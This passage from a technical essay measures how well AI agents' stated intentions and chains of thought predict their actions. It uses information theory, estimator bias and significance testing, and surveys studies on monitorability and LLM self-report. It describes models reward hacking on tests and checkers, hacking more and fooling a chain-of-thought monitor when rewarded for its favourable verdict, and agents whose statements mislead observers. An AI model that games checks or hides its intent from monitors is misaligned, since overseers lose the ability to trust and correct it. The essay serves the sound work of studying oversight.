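| "I'll probably share" | 40 | 26 |
| "I'll keep the coins" | 20 | 2 |

If a coder keeps all three statements separate, the statements remove 0.343 bits of uncertainty and U is 0.37. If the coder files the first two under "share", the reduction falls to 0.253 bits and U to 0.27, because the coding loses the information in the word "probably".

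No coding scheme can do the reverse. If c(S) is the code that a scheme gives to statement S, then:

I(S;A) = I(c(S);A) + I(S;A|c(S))

The last term is the information about the action that the full wording adds once the code is known. It can't be negative, so the code never carries more information about the action than the sentence did. This is the data processing inequality. Coding the statements doesn't change H(A), so U can only fall or stay the same. It stays the same for the four-wording agent, since "I'll share" and "let's split it" predict the same thing.

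The effect of merging categories of action is less predictable, because merging can lower both H(A) and I(S;A). For example, suppose a software agent says "I'll edit" or "I'll email" equally often and always takes the kind of action it stated. Half of its edits are to live code and half to test code, and half of its emails go to customers and half to colleagues.

| Action categories | H(A) | I(S;A) | U |
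| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four actions | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Edits / emails | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reaches customers (live code, customer email) / stays inside | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The categories should follow from the decision that the statement is meant to inform. An engineer who worries about customers, for example, should use the last grouping, even though the statements don't help her predict the agent's actions under it. An analyst who instead tried several groupings and published the best result could report anything from 0 to 1 for the same agent.

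The data processing inequality also assumes that the coder works from the sentence alone. A coder who has seen the action can add information that wasn't in the sentence. Suppose an agent's statements are unrelated to its actions, and in 100 rounds it says "share" 30 times, "keep" 30 times and something vague, such as "let's see how this goes", 40 times. It shares half the time after each. A coder who hasn't seen the actions marks the vague statements as unclear and finds no information. A coder who knows the outcomes reads each vague statement as a hint of what followed. That moves 20 rounds into "said share, shared" and 20 into "said keep, kept", which raises the match rate to 70% and I(S;A) to 0.119 bits. A language model that does the coding should likewise see only the part of each transcript that comes before the action.

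### Predicting the action from the raw text

Counting doesn't work without coding. If all 100 statements differ, each occurs once and is followed by a single action, so the H(A|S) estimated from the counts is 0 and U is 1, whether or not the agent's statements predict its actions.

A predictor avoids this problem. It can be a regression on the words of the statement, a language model or a person, as long as it reads a statement and returns a probability for every action. The analyst trains it on some episodes and computes its average log loss on others. Like the literal-reading loss, its expected loss on these new episodes is H(A|S) plus an average divergence that is never negative, so it is at least H(A|S). The episodes must be new because a predictor can memorise which action followed which sentence in its training data, and its loss there can fall to 0 for the same reason the counted entropy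 did.

The loss on fresh data is an average over a sample, so it has a margin of error too. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) gives an interval that holds for any population if the loss in a single episode is bounded. For a predictor that gives every action at least a 1% chance, the loss per episode is at most 6.64 bits. The 95% interval extends 0.90 bits either side of the average with 100 test episodes, and 0.29 bits with 1,000. The interval allows for the worst case, so the actual error will usually be smaller.

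Subtracting the predictor's loss with the statement from its loss without it gives an estimate of I(S;A). This estimate is generally neither an upper nor a lower bound, because both losses tend to overestimate the corresponding entropies. If there are only a few action categories, the engineer can measure H(A) quite well by counting. Subtracting the loss with the statement from H(A) then tends to underestimate I(S;A), which is safer than overestimating it when deciding how far to rely on an agent.

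McAllester and Stratos used the difference of entropies to estimate that pairs of related news articles shared 120 bits. When they shuffled the pairs, so that the articles should have shared almost nothing, the estimate was −2.4 bits. Statements and actions can be shuffled just as easily, and if a predictor still seems to gain from shuffled statements, there is a data leak somewhere.

Statements can be informative even when the loss is high, because the predictor may interpret them poorly. If the engineer tries several predictors and keeps the best, she needs another batch of fresh episodes to measure its loss.

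### Usable information

An overseer may want a measure that reflects the predictor's limits. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would decipher them. But someone who has no key and cannot break the cipher predicts the opponent no better with the messages than without them.

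Their definition restricts the observer to a family V of predictors that she could actually run. In the present notation:

H_V(A|S) = the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in V achieves when it reads S

I_V(S→A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A|S)

H_V(A) is the lowest loss a predictor in V can achieve without the statement. V must include predictors that don't use the statement, which keeps I_V from going below 0. If V contains every possible predictor, I_V is ordinary mutual information.

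An honest agent's actions can also be hard to predict from its statements. Suppose that each round an agent says "I'll share if this digit of pi is even", names a different digit far down the expansion, and always does what it said. Each statement gives an observer with a computer about 1 bit of information about the agent's action, but gives no information to an observer without one.

Processing data can increase its usable information, which the data processing inequality rules out for Shannon information. Xu and colleagues point out that an encrypted text carries the same Shannon information about its subject as the original, yet decrypting it raises the usable information from roughly zero to a substantial amount. Similarly, a specialist who codes an agent's technical notes as "will change live data" or "won't" discards Shannon information but may give the overseer far more information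 she can use.

The measure has a direction, from statement to action, and depends on V, the family of predictors available to the observer. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* notes that an observer limited to linear predictors may get little from a signal that encodes the answer in a complicated way, however high the mutual information. A report of the score should therefore name the predictor, the instructions it received and the data it learned from. Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate from samples comes close to the true I_V if the family isn't too rich for the number of samples. A very flexible family overfits, but restricting the family too much can hide the relationship between statement and action.

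### Monitors that read chains of thought

The fullest application of these ideas to language models concerns reasoning text, which differs from a stated intention but raises the same measurement problem. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) consider a monitor that reads a prompt X and a chain of thought Z, then predicts whether the model's output O will have some property Y, such as cheating on a test. They ask how much more accurate the best possible monitor is when it reads Z as well as X.

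They prove that this gain in accuracy is at most √(2·I(Y;Z|X)), with the information measured in nats (1.443 bits each). I(Y;Z|X) measures how much, on average, the reasoning changes the probabilities that a monitor should assign. If that change is small, the monitor's best guess can't become much more accurate. The bound can be halved to √(I(Y;Z|X)/2), because when one probability distribution changes into another, no single probability can rise by more than half of the total change. For Agent 1, whose statements raise an observer's accuracy by 40 percentage points, the published bound is 86 points and the tighter one is 43.

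The property depends only on the output and the prompt, so the information in the reasoning splits into two parts:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

If the reasoning carries no information about the output, the left side is 0. Both terms on the right are then 0, and the monitor gains nothing. Non-zero mutual information between reasoning and output is therefore necessary, but it isn't sufficient, because all of that information may be in the last term. For example, a chain of thought can reveal which variable names a program will use without revealing whether the program cheats. A second reason is that statements can carry information about the action in question without ever changing an observer's best guess, as Agent 4's do.

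Real monitors also fall short of the best possible one, and Anwar and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The information gap is the monitor's failure to work out from the reasoning what output will follow. The elicitation error is its failure to judge whether a given output has the property. An engineer who reads "I'll tidy up the customer tables" may not foresee the next command, which is an information gap. If she foresees the command but doesn't realise that it deletes records, she makes an elicitation error. Each error is measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and their sum puts an upper limit on how much accuracy the monitor loses. A glossary of the agent's habits would help with the information gap, and training in database commands would help with the elicitation error.

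In the experiments, versions of the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters learned by trial and error in three settings. The first used MBPP, a set of short programming problems, each with two visible tests and one hidden test. The second used BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, with a checker that accepted some wrong answers. In the third, the model translated mathematical statements into the formal language Lean 4 and earned its reward if the result compiled, even if it didn't mean the same as the original. "Hacking" is earning the reward without solving the task. Another copy of Qwen2.5, the monitor, read the prompt and reasoning and judged whether the model was hacking. The models were rewarded for the task alone, for the task and a favourable verdict from the monitor, or for both plus high mutual information between reasoning and output.

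| Setting | Reward | Mutual information (nats) | Monitor accuracy | Hacking rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MBPP | Task | 0.002 | 92% | 96% |
| MBPP | Task, monitor | 0.004 | 28% | 72% |
| MBPP | Task, monitor, information | 0.030 | 89% | 12% |
| BigMath | Task | −0.116 | 32% | 99% |
| BigMath | Task, monitor | −0.160 | 6% | 97% |
| BigMath | Task, monitor, information | 0.069 | 94% | 1% |
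| Lean 4 | Task | 0.019 | 16% | 85% |
| Lean 4 | Task, monitor | 0.023 | 0.8% | 98% |
| Lean 4 | Task, monitor, information | 0.059 | 51% | 26% |

Adding the information reward raised monitor accuracy and reduced hacking in all three settings, most of all in BigMath. This is an impressive practical result, but the table gives weaker support for the claim that mutual information tracks how well a monitor performs.

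In the first row, the monitor is right 92% of the time even though the reasoning carries almost no information. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the gain over a monitor that doesn't see the reasoning. Because 96% of the outputs were hacks, a monitor that always answered "hack" would have been right more often. In Lean 4, a model that Anwar and colleagues trained on the true goal had the same mutual information as the one trained on the task reward (0.019 nats), but monitor accuracy was 79% for the first and 16% for the second. The first model's hacking rate was 7%, so a monitor that usually answers "no hack" is much more accurate on it than on the model trained on the task reward.

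Anwar and colleagues write that the monitor reward lowered mutual information further in all three settings, but the final values support this only for BigMath. During training with that reward, the rank correlation between mutual information and monitor accuracy was 0.93 in MBPP, 0.87 in BigMath and −0.10 in Lean 4. Two quantities that both drift downwards correlate strongly whether or not one affects the other. Over shorter stretches of training, which remove some of the drift, the ordinary correlations were 0.84 in MBPP and 0.48 in BigMath.

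The negative values in the table are estimation errors, since the true quantity can't be below 0. The estimator has the model write several chains of thought for one prompt. It then compares the probability the model assigns to an output after the chain that led to it with the average probability it assigns to that output across all the chains. An analyst could apply this method to stated intentions, using an agent's statements from repeated runs of one task. The expected estimate can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of runs. With eight runs, that limit is 3 bits, which is high enough for up to eight categories of action.

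The more serious limitation is that the probabilities come from the model itself, so the estimate measures how much information the model can extract from its own text. In a side experiment with simple equations, the run with by far the highest estimate was one in which the monitor could understand very little of the reasoning. Measuring what an overseer learns requires probabilities from the overseer or a similar predictor.

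### OpenAI's monitorability metric

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, build that dependence into their definition. At OpenAI, they define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of an agent's actions, and note that a faithful explanation in French is unmonitorable to a monitor that doesn't know French. Their metric multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

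The true positive rate is the share of episodes with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of episodes without it that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that flags half of all episodes at random scores 0.25, and one that always gives the same verdict, like the "hack every time" monitor above, scores 0.

Guan and colleagues chose the product because models differ in how often they show the property, and a metric that moves with that frequency can't compare them. Suppose a monitor has both rates at 99%:

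| Measure | Property in 50% of episodes | Property in 1% of episodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| g-mean² | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| F1 (a common blend of precision and recall) | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.919 | 0.060 |
| U | 0.919 | 0.737 |

Accuracy stays constant here only because the two rates are equal. By this standard, mutual information and even U are poor measures for ranking models. Unlike the product, however, they reflect the fact that half of the monitor's flags are false alarms when the property is present in 1% of episodes.

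The product also separates honest agents from consistent liars. A monitor that takes statements literally and flags "keep" scores 0.81 on Agent 1, 0.01 on Agent 2 and 0 on Agent 3. But the product can rank a useful monitor below a coin toss, which scores 0.25. A monitor that catches a fifth of the cases and never raises a false alarm scores only 0.20. If the property is present half the time, that monitor provides 0.108 bits of information, while the coin toss provides none. The metric also requires a yes-or-no property and verdict, so an agent with eight kinds of action would need a separate score for each.

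Some of the procedure applies directly to stated intentions. One of Guan and colleagues' monitors sees only the chain of thought, with every tool call and final answer removed, which is the blind coding of step 3. It did much better than a monitor that saw only the actions and final answers. Anwar and colleagues note that when the output settles the property, an unlimited observer couldn't do better with the reasoning than with the output. The reasoning must therefore put the relevant facts in a form that a limited monitor can use. When a model showed too little of the target behaviour for a confident result, Guan and colleagues excluded that evaluation for every model, so that all the averages covered the same tests.

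### Why counting overstates the information

Small samples look more regular than the process behind them, so estimating entropy from observed frequencies gives too low a value on average. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves this for any number of categories. For example, two tosses of a fair coin match half the time, which gives an estimate of 0 bits, and differ half the time, which gives 1 bit. The average estimate is therefore 0.5 bits, while the coin's true entropy is 1 bit.

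The error is larger for H(A|S) than for H(A), because each statement has only its own few episodes to count. Their difference, I(S;A), therefore comes out too high. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the leading term. For r kinds of statement, s kinds of action and n episodes, counting overstates the mutual information by about:

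(r − 1)(s − 1) / 2n nats

For ten statements, ten actions and 100 episodes, this is 81/200 = 0.405 nats, or 0.58 bits. If the actions are equally common, an agent whose statements are unrelated to its behaviour will get a U of about 0.18. The formula is only a first approximation, and the exact average is about 0.69 bits when all the statements and actions are equally common.

Subtracting the formula's value from the estimate removes most of the bias, and Bâ shows that the corrected estimate has the same large-sample behaviour as the original. In the ten-by-ten example, the correction would leave about 0.1 bits. In the original share-or-keep table, it only lowers the estimate from 0.296 bits to 0.289, because the two-by-two table averages 25 episodes per cell.

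The correction can fail when tables are thinly filled. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applies it to tables built from neural networks. In one group of 56 sparse tables, it turned an average of 2.586 bits into −1.153, which is impossible and therefore a useful warning. The paper adds that more elaborate corrections "fail silently". The simple correction can also fail silently. With 100 different statements and two equally common actions, counting gives 1 bit whether or not the statements and actions are related. The correction subtracts 0.71 bits, leaving a plausible 0.29.

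Collecting more episodes or using fewer categories addresses the underlying problem, which is too few samples per category. *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* shows that estimates from raw counts become reliable only when samples greatly outnumber categories, and it states its error bounds for at least 15 samples per category. A ten-by-ten table has 100 cells, so it would need at least 1,500 episodes to meet that threshold. Each extra code preserves some information but also adds some bias.

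### Limits on what a sample can prove

McAllester and Stratos prove a limit on methods that compute a lower bound on mutual information from N samples. If a method's bound is correct at least 99% of the time for every possible population, it will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats. For 100 episodes, that is about 20 bits.

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the mutual information between whole transcripts of what an agent said and whole transcripts of what it did, and all 100 of her samples are different. She would see this if the agent had a practically endless supply of transcripts, but she would very probably see it too if the supply were only a few hundred thousand. She can't distinguish the two cases from the data, so no valid lower bound on the mutual information can exceed the entropy of the smaller supply.

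When actions fall into ten categories, the limit hardly matters, because the mutual information can't exceed 3.32 bits. This is a strong reason to fix a short list of actions, even when the statements stay as free text. But the theorem doesn't show that 100 episodes are enough to estimate the mutual information well when it is below the limit.

### Permutation tests and bootstrap intervals

A permutation test shows whether chance could explain the score. The analyst shuffles the actions among the episodes and recalculates I(S;A), repeating this a few thousand times. The shuffled tables keep the same row and column totals, so they have much the same upward bias as the real table would if statements and actions were unrelated. In the ten-by-ten example, the shuffles would average nearly 0.7 bits, so a measured 0.7 would not be evidence that statements predict actions. If fewer than 5% of the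 shuffles reach the measured value, the result passes the usual threshold for statistical significance.

When every cell has plenty of episodes, a chi-square test can serve as a shortcut. If statements and actions are unrelated, 2n times the estimate in nats follows a chi-square distribution with (r − 1)(s − 1) degrees of freedom. The mean of that distribution equals its degrees of freedom, so dividing the mean by 2n gives the bias formula. Bâ connects this result to Wilks' theorem. For the share-or-keep table, 2n times the estimate is 41, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84.

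A score can pass the test and still be small. With two statements and two actions, the test can detect a score of about 0.03 bits from 100 episodes and 0.0003 bits from 10,000. A score of 0.0003 bits would be useless to an overseer.

The analyst needs an interval for the size of the score. She can get one with a bootstrap, drawing 100 episodes with replacement from her original 100 and recalculating U. Some episodes will appear more than once and others not at all. She repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the results is a rough interval. For the share-or-keep table, the standard large-sample formula gives 0.14 to 0.45 bits, so the upper end is about three times the lower end even though the table is well filled. A bootstrap should give a similar interval.

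Bootstrap samples contain repeats, so they look more regular than the original data, which adds the upward bias a second time. Mutual information estimates also can't go below 0, so the bootstrap interval will almost always lie above 0, even for statements unrelated to the agent's actions. The interval is therefore useful for estimating how strong a relationship is, but the permutation test is the right way to check whether one exists.

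Episodes often come in groups, such as 20 runs of each of five tasks. Runs of the same task resemble one another, so these 100 runs provide less information than single runs of 100 different tasks would. To account for this, the analyst can resample tasks first and then runs within each task, which is a version of the hierarchical bootstrap that Guan and colleagues use for their standard errors.

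### Pooled tasks and changing behaviour

Pooling data across tasks puts more observations in each table, but it can create a relationship between statements and actions that doesn't exist within any single task. This can happen because the task may determine both the statement and the action, as the coloured light did.

The remedy is to condition on the task, but this increases the sampling bias. With m tasks, the bias of I(S;A|X) is m times the pooled bias, provided that every statement and action is possible in every task. For 100 episodes with two possible statements and two possible actions, splitting the data into ten tasks raises the bias from 0.007 to 0.07 bits. The earlier split by the partner's last move had only two groups and gave an estimate of 0.061 bits, or about 0.047 after correction. Its chi-square value is 8.4 on two degrees of freedom, with a p-value of about 0.015, but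 some cells hold only two or three rounds, so the evidence that the statements help predict actions beyond what the partner's last move predicts is weak.

Change over time has the same effect as a change of task. Suppose an agent says "share" in 80% of its first 50 rounds and shares in 80% of them, with no connection between the two. In the next 50 rounds both figures are 20%, again with no connection. The pooled table has a match rate of 68% and 0.096 bits of mutual information. That would be highly significant in an ordinary permutation test, because shuffling across all 100 rounds removes the drift as well as any link between statements and actions within rounds. Shuffling within each half preserves the drift, and the result is no longer significant.

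Drift is common in agents that learn. On MBPP, the model that Anwar and colleagues trained with the monitor did less reward hacking for about the first 400 steps and then went back to it, so one score for all 1,500 steps would describe neither period. The models in *When Agents Lie* changed within ten rounds, without any training. Scoring successive blocks of episodes separately shows such changes but gives wider intervals. A new version of the agent needs a new record.

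The test episodes for a predictor also need to be chosen carefully. If the analyst picks them at random, each will closely resemble some of the training episodes, and the predictor can improve its score by recognising the task or the period instead of using the statement. Training on earlier episodes and testing on later ones, with whole tasks held out of training, is closer to the situation of an overseer, who also has only past episodes to work from.

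## What experiments on people and language models have found

No published study appears to report an uncertainty coefficient (U) for stated intentions. Psychologists usually report correlations, and researchers who test language models report correlations, match rates or average errors, mostly without the table of counts needed to calculate U. An analyst can still convert some of these figures to bits by making an assumption about the data, and can use others to set an upper limit on the uncertainty about an action that remains once the stated intention is known. The values in bits below are not in the papers but come from applying the formulas for entropy and mutual information to the published figures.

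### People's intentions in bits

Paschal Sheeran's review *Intention–Behavior Relations* (2002) combined earlier meta-analyses covering 422 studies and found an average correlation of .53 between people's intentions and their later behaviour. Psychologists often quote this figure, but it is at the high end of the estimates. The human benchmark of .47 that Kocielnik and colleagues use comes from a 2001 meta-analysis by Christopher Armitage and Mark Conner, and they give a range of about .25 to .50.

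A correlation r determines the mutual information if intentions and behaviour follow a joint normal distribution. This means that both are bell-shaped, and that behaviour rises in a straight line with intention, plus random variation of constant size. Then:

I(S;A) = −½ · log₂(1 − r²)

Knowing a person's intention narrows the bell curve of their possible behaviour to √(1 − r²) times its original width, where r is the correlation between intention and behaviour. Each halving of the width removes 1 bit of uncertainty, so the intention provides −log₂ √(1 − r²) bits. At r = .53, the curve keeps 85% of its width and the intention provides 0.24 bits. A correlation of .47 provides 0.18 bits, and one of .20, the usual upper limit for broad traits, provides 0.03 bits. A full bit would require a correlation of .87.

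U has no counterpart for continuous measures of behaviour, because the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on its unit. For example, time spent exercising has a higher entropy in minutes than in hours. The familiar claim that intentions explain 28% of the variance in behaviour comes from squaring a correlation of .53, and does not measure how many bits of uncertainty intentions remove.

Many actions either happen or don't, so the assumption that behaviour is normally distributed is often wrong. Suppose that intention and behaviour are normal, with a correlation of .53, but a researcher records only whether each is above its median. The two records then agree for 68% of people, and the mutual information falls from 0.24 to 0.09 bits. If the correlation of .53 is instead between two yes-or-no answers that each split evenly, the answers match 76.5% of the time and the mutual information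 is 0.21 bits. The share-or-keep agent's statements and actions have a correlation of .61, so its statements are somewhat more informative about its actions than the average person's intentions are about theirs.

Experiments can test whether changing someone's intention changes what they do, which a correlation can't show. In *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006), Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions compared with a control group. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36.

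The drop from 0.66 to 0.36 is consistent with intentions having as much influence as the correlation of .53 suggests. If that correlation were entirely due to intentions causing behaviour, a rise of 0.66 in intention would produce a rise of 0.66 × .53 = 0.35 in behaviour, almost exactly what the experiments found. The agreement may be partly luck, because the two reviews cover different studies, and a programme that persuades people to exercise may also affect their behaviour in ways that don't depend on their intentions.

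### Specific intentions and broad traits

Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether language models' self-reports also predict behaviour better when they concern a specific act. Eleven models answered questions about a particular task, such as how far they agreed with "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". For comparison, the models completed a Big Five inventory, which measures broad personality traits with items such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious".

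The models then did four tasks: a gambling game in which they turned over cards, questions answered under social pressure (to measure sycophancy), a two-stage test of how well their confidence matched their accuracy (to measure honesty), and a word-association test of implicit bias. The prompts did not tell them to be consistent. Each model went through 54 combinations of temperature (a setting for how random its output is), random seed, system prompt and questionnaire version, and the correlations are across those combinations.

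| Task | Self-report | Correlation, one session | Bits | Correlation, separate sessions | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty | Attitude | .67 | 0.43 | .53 | 0.24 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | .47 | 0.18 | −.07 | 0.00 |
| Card game | Intention | .22 | 0.04 | .12 | 0.01 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −.59 | 0.31 | −.66 | 0.41 |

The values in bits are rough because they assume normality and are calculated from correlations that Kocielnik and colleagues averaged over the models. Averaging can also hide information. If half the models had a correlation of .5 and the other half −.5, the average would be 0, even though each model's answers would carry 0.21 bits about its own behaviour. Calculating U would require the joint distribution of answers and task scores for each model.

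When models completed the questionnaire and the task in the same session, the average correlation was .25 over all four tasks and .40 without the implicit-bias test. Kocielnik and colleagues describe .40 as human-level, which seems generous. The largest correlation, for honesty, is with the models' attitude towards a behaviour, which is closer to a preference than to a stated intention. The two tasks that support a positive link between intention and behaviour have correlations of .47 and .22. The human benchmark also compares different people, while these correlations compare runs of the same model.

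The broad traits predicted almost nothing. On the first three tasks, the best Big Five correlations were .06 to .07. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three were statistically significant, fewer than the roughly four expected by chance, and two of those three were in the opposite direction from what the theory predicted.

The implicit-bias result follows the consistent liar's pattern. Models that reported a stronger intention to sort words without bias gave more stereotyped responses. Kocielnik and colleagues expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it, and they counted negative correlations on this task as support for the theory. An observer who knew about the reversal could use the stated intention to predict the responses, and in separate sessions this self-report carries more information than any other in the table.

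The averages also combine models with very different results. Self-reports from Claude 4.5 Haiku had an average correlation of .75 and those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet −.53, so even two models from one company can differ in whether the correlation is positive or negative.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared 25 models' agreement with general preference statements to their choices in short scenarios derived from those statements. The self-reports predicted the choices poorly, and often failed even to predict which models would show more of a trait than others. Part of the reason may be that general statements leave out their exceptions. The paper describes a model that says it tends to recommend putting the other person's perspective first, but advises against doing so when that person's opinion is plainly harmful.

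### Whether the model can still see what it said

The largest change in the table is for sycophancy, where the correlation fell from .47 to −.07 when the questionnaire and the task were in separate sessions. The models' questionnaire answers were fairly stable across the two kinds of session (a correlation of .59), but their sycophancy in the task was not (−.02). The presence of the questionnaire seems to have changed what the models did.

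The questionnaire came in two opposite versions, such as a cautious and a risk-seeking one for the card game. Models asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it, which Kocielnik and colleagues call priming. The version can therefore set both the statement and the action, as the coloured light did. If so, some of the 0.18 bits for sycophancy would disappear for an observer who knew which version the model had received. Alternatively, the model may have read its own answers and followed them, as the follower did. Both explanations would produce the same correlation, so distinguishing them would require a replacement test in which the questionnaire stays the same but the model's answers change.

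On the implicit-bias test, behaviour correlated at .98 between the two kinds of session, and separating the sessions made little difference to how well the self-report predicted behaviour. When training has fixed a model's behaviour, a self-report can predict it even if the questionnaire isn't in the model's context when it acts. For honesty, the correlation between sessions was in between, at .45, and the self-report kept most of its predictive value.

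Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B, still had a clearly positive average correlation across separate sessions. LLaMA's rose from .38 to .66, while Qwen 235B's fell from .72 to −.14. If an engineer interviewed an agent in one session and deployed it in another, the interview would not have reliably helped her predict its actions for nine of these models. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore recommend that safety tests use separate sessions.

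Kocielnik and colleagues gave language models 30 character descriptions to play. The descriptions made self-reports more stable across sessions but did not make behaviour match them. For honesty, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour fell from .53 to .38. An earlier paper by members of the same team, *The Personality Illusion* (2025), found much the same. A statistical model could detect from the self-reports whether a language model had received a personality description, but could not do so reliably from the language model's sycophancy or risk-taking.

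In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) showed models their own earlier statements. The models played the first player in the Trust Game, who receives $10 and decides how much to send to a partner. The amount sent is tripled, and the partner decides how much to return. The researchers first asked each model to rank groups of people, for example by age or education, by how trusting they would be. The model then played the game as 50 fictional people, and the researchers compared the predicted ranking with the average amounts sent.

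| Ranking in the model's prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| The model's own, slightly altered | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |

The figures are rank correlations between the model's behaviour and a ranking, where 1 means the same order. The last row uses the altered ranking. Both Llama models followed their own rankings more closely when they could see them. If they had been following any ranking they read, they should have followed the altered ones just as closely, but they didn't. Their agreement with their own rankings may therefore come partly from whatever produced those rankings. The evidence is thin because it rests on 50 characters and some attributes have very few groups. For US citizenship, every published correlation is either 1 or −1.

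These rankings are also beliefs about other people, so they aren't stated intentions. The prompt told the model to include its belief, desire and intention, and to finish with "Finally, I will give ___ dollars". The researchers took the number in that sentence as the action. In a simulation made only of text, the same sentence can therefore be both the stated intention and the action.

### How the way of asking changes the gap

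Researchers can widen or close the gap between a model's stated values and its choices by changing which answers it may give. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied 24 models using a set of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They found each model's stated ranking by asking it which value mattered more in many pairs, and its revealed ranking by giving it 3,000 dilemmas in which each action favoured some values over others. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings.

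When the models had to choose a side every time, the correlation varied widely. For LLaMA-3.1-405B it was about .2. It rose to about .7 when the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions and the researchers left those answers out of the ranking. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below, because so few definite choices remained.

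The same thing can happen with stated intentions. Suppose an agent chooses to share or keep in each of 100 rounds. In 40 of them it has a settled plan, which it carries out 90% of the time. In the other 60 it hasn't decided, and it will toss a coin whatever it says. It shares and keeps equally often, and its statements are also evenly split.

| Treatment of the undecided rounds | Match rate | U |
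| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent must say "share" or "keep", so it picks one at random | 66% | 0.075 |
| The analyst leaves them out | 90% | 0.531 |
| "I haven't decided" counts as a third statement | 90% when it names an action | 0.212 |

The agent behaves the same way in all three rows. Forcing an answer hides the rounds in which its stated intention predicts its action, while leaving out the undecided rounds gives a score that applies to only 40% of its behaviour. The third row is the most useful to an overseer because it includes every round and lets the agent warn her when it doesn't know. Mahajan and colleagues had a reason to leave neutral answers out of their rankings, since ties would have made the rank correlation hard to interpret. Mutual information doesn't need a ranking, so an analyst can keep those answers. Calculating it for these models would require the stated preference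 and the choice for each comparison.

Reminding the models of their values did not reliably help either. When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking into its system prompt, the correlation rose for a few models and fell for many, including every Claude model they tested. They cite earlier work in which such reminders helped more with three values than with six. Sixteen ranked values may be too many to apply to a dilemma.

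### From one line to six rounds

Words and actions match most closely in poker, where the model states its move immediately before making it. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, three models play Texas Hold'em against copies of themselves. In some conditions, the model reasons about its hand, writes its decision (fold, check, call or raise) on a labelled line, and then gives the command that the software carries out. The labelled line is S and the command is A.

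| Model | Mismatch, labelled line | Most uncertainty the line can leave (bits) | Mismatch, decision inferred from free text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 0.07 | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1.4% | 0.13 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.8% | 0.16 | 22.0% |

The third column uses Fano's inequality with four possible actions. Predicting that Haiku will take the action named in its labelled line is wrong 0.7% of the time, so H(A|S) can't exceed 0.07 bits. U also depends on how often each action occurred. If H(A) is at least 1 bit, which seems likely with four possible actions, U is at least 0.84 for all three models. The decision logs are public, so someone could calculate U exactly.

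The last column shows how much the results depend on how statements are coded. The program that inferred decisions from free text used the last phrase such as "should raise" that it found in the reasoning. This method raised Haiku's apparent mismatch from 0.7% to 26.4%, and Fano's limit from 0.07 to 1.25 bits. It also found no decision in about half of Haiku's responses. Having the model state its decision on a labelled line avoids these errors, although this requirement might itself make the model more consistent. DeepSeek-Reasoner omitted the line from 38% of its responses in the run that gave the 1.4% figure.

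The study found more errors at an earlier step, when Haiku turned its stated rule into a decision. In one run, Haiku had to write down its estimated chance of winning, the odds that the pot offered, a rule for using the two, and then its decision. In one case it estimated a 42% chance of winning when the pot odds required only 16.7%. Under its own rule it should have raised, but it decided to call because of the hand's "marginal strength". In 218 of 1,928 decisions (11.3%), Haiku departed from the study's reference strategy because it misapplied a rule it had just stated correctly. All but one of these 218 decisions were more cautious than the rule. In a later comparison, telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically roughly halved the rate of these errors.

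An observer who treated the rule as the stated intention would therefore have been misled fairly often. She could learn to expect the direction of the errors, so some of her literal-reading loss would be divergence. An observer who waited for the labelled decision would have almost no loss, but she would have almost no time left to act on the information.

In a second experiment by Mannekote and colleagues, each model role-played one character through several rounds of the Trust Game, against a partner who returned the same amount each round ($1, $3 or $5) if it had the money. The model first forecast how much it would send. The average error grew almost steadily as the forecasts went from one round ahead to six, except when Llama 3.1 8B played against the partners who returned $3 or $5.

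The researchers fixed the partner's behaviour and described it to the model in advance, so surprises from the partner can't explain the growing error. Chance isn't a good explanation either if they used their usual temperature of 0.05, at which a model makes nearly the same choice every time. In that case, one run of the game would predict a second run very well, probably better than the model's forecasts did. These forecasts are close to stated intentions, since they name the agent's own action in dollars before it happens. But the average error isn't enough to calculate U, which requires a table of forecast amounts against actual amounts for each distance.

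### Plans with many steps

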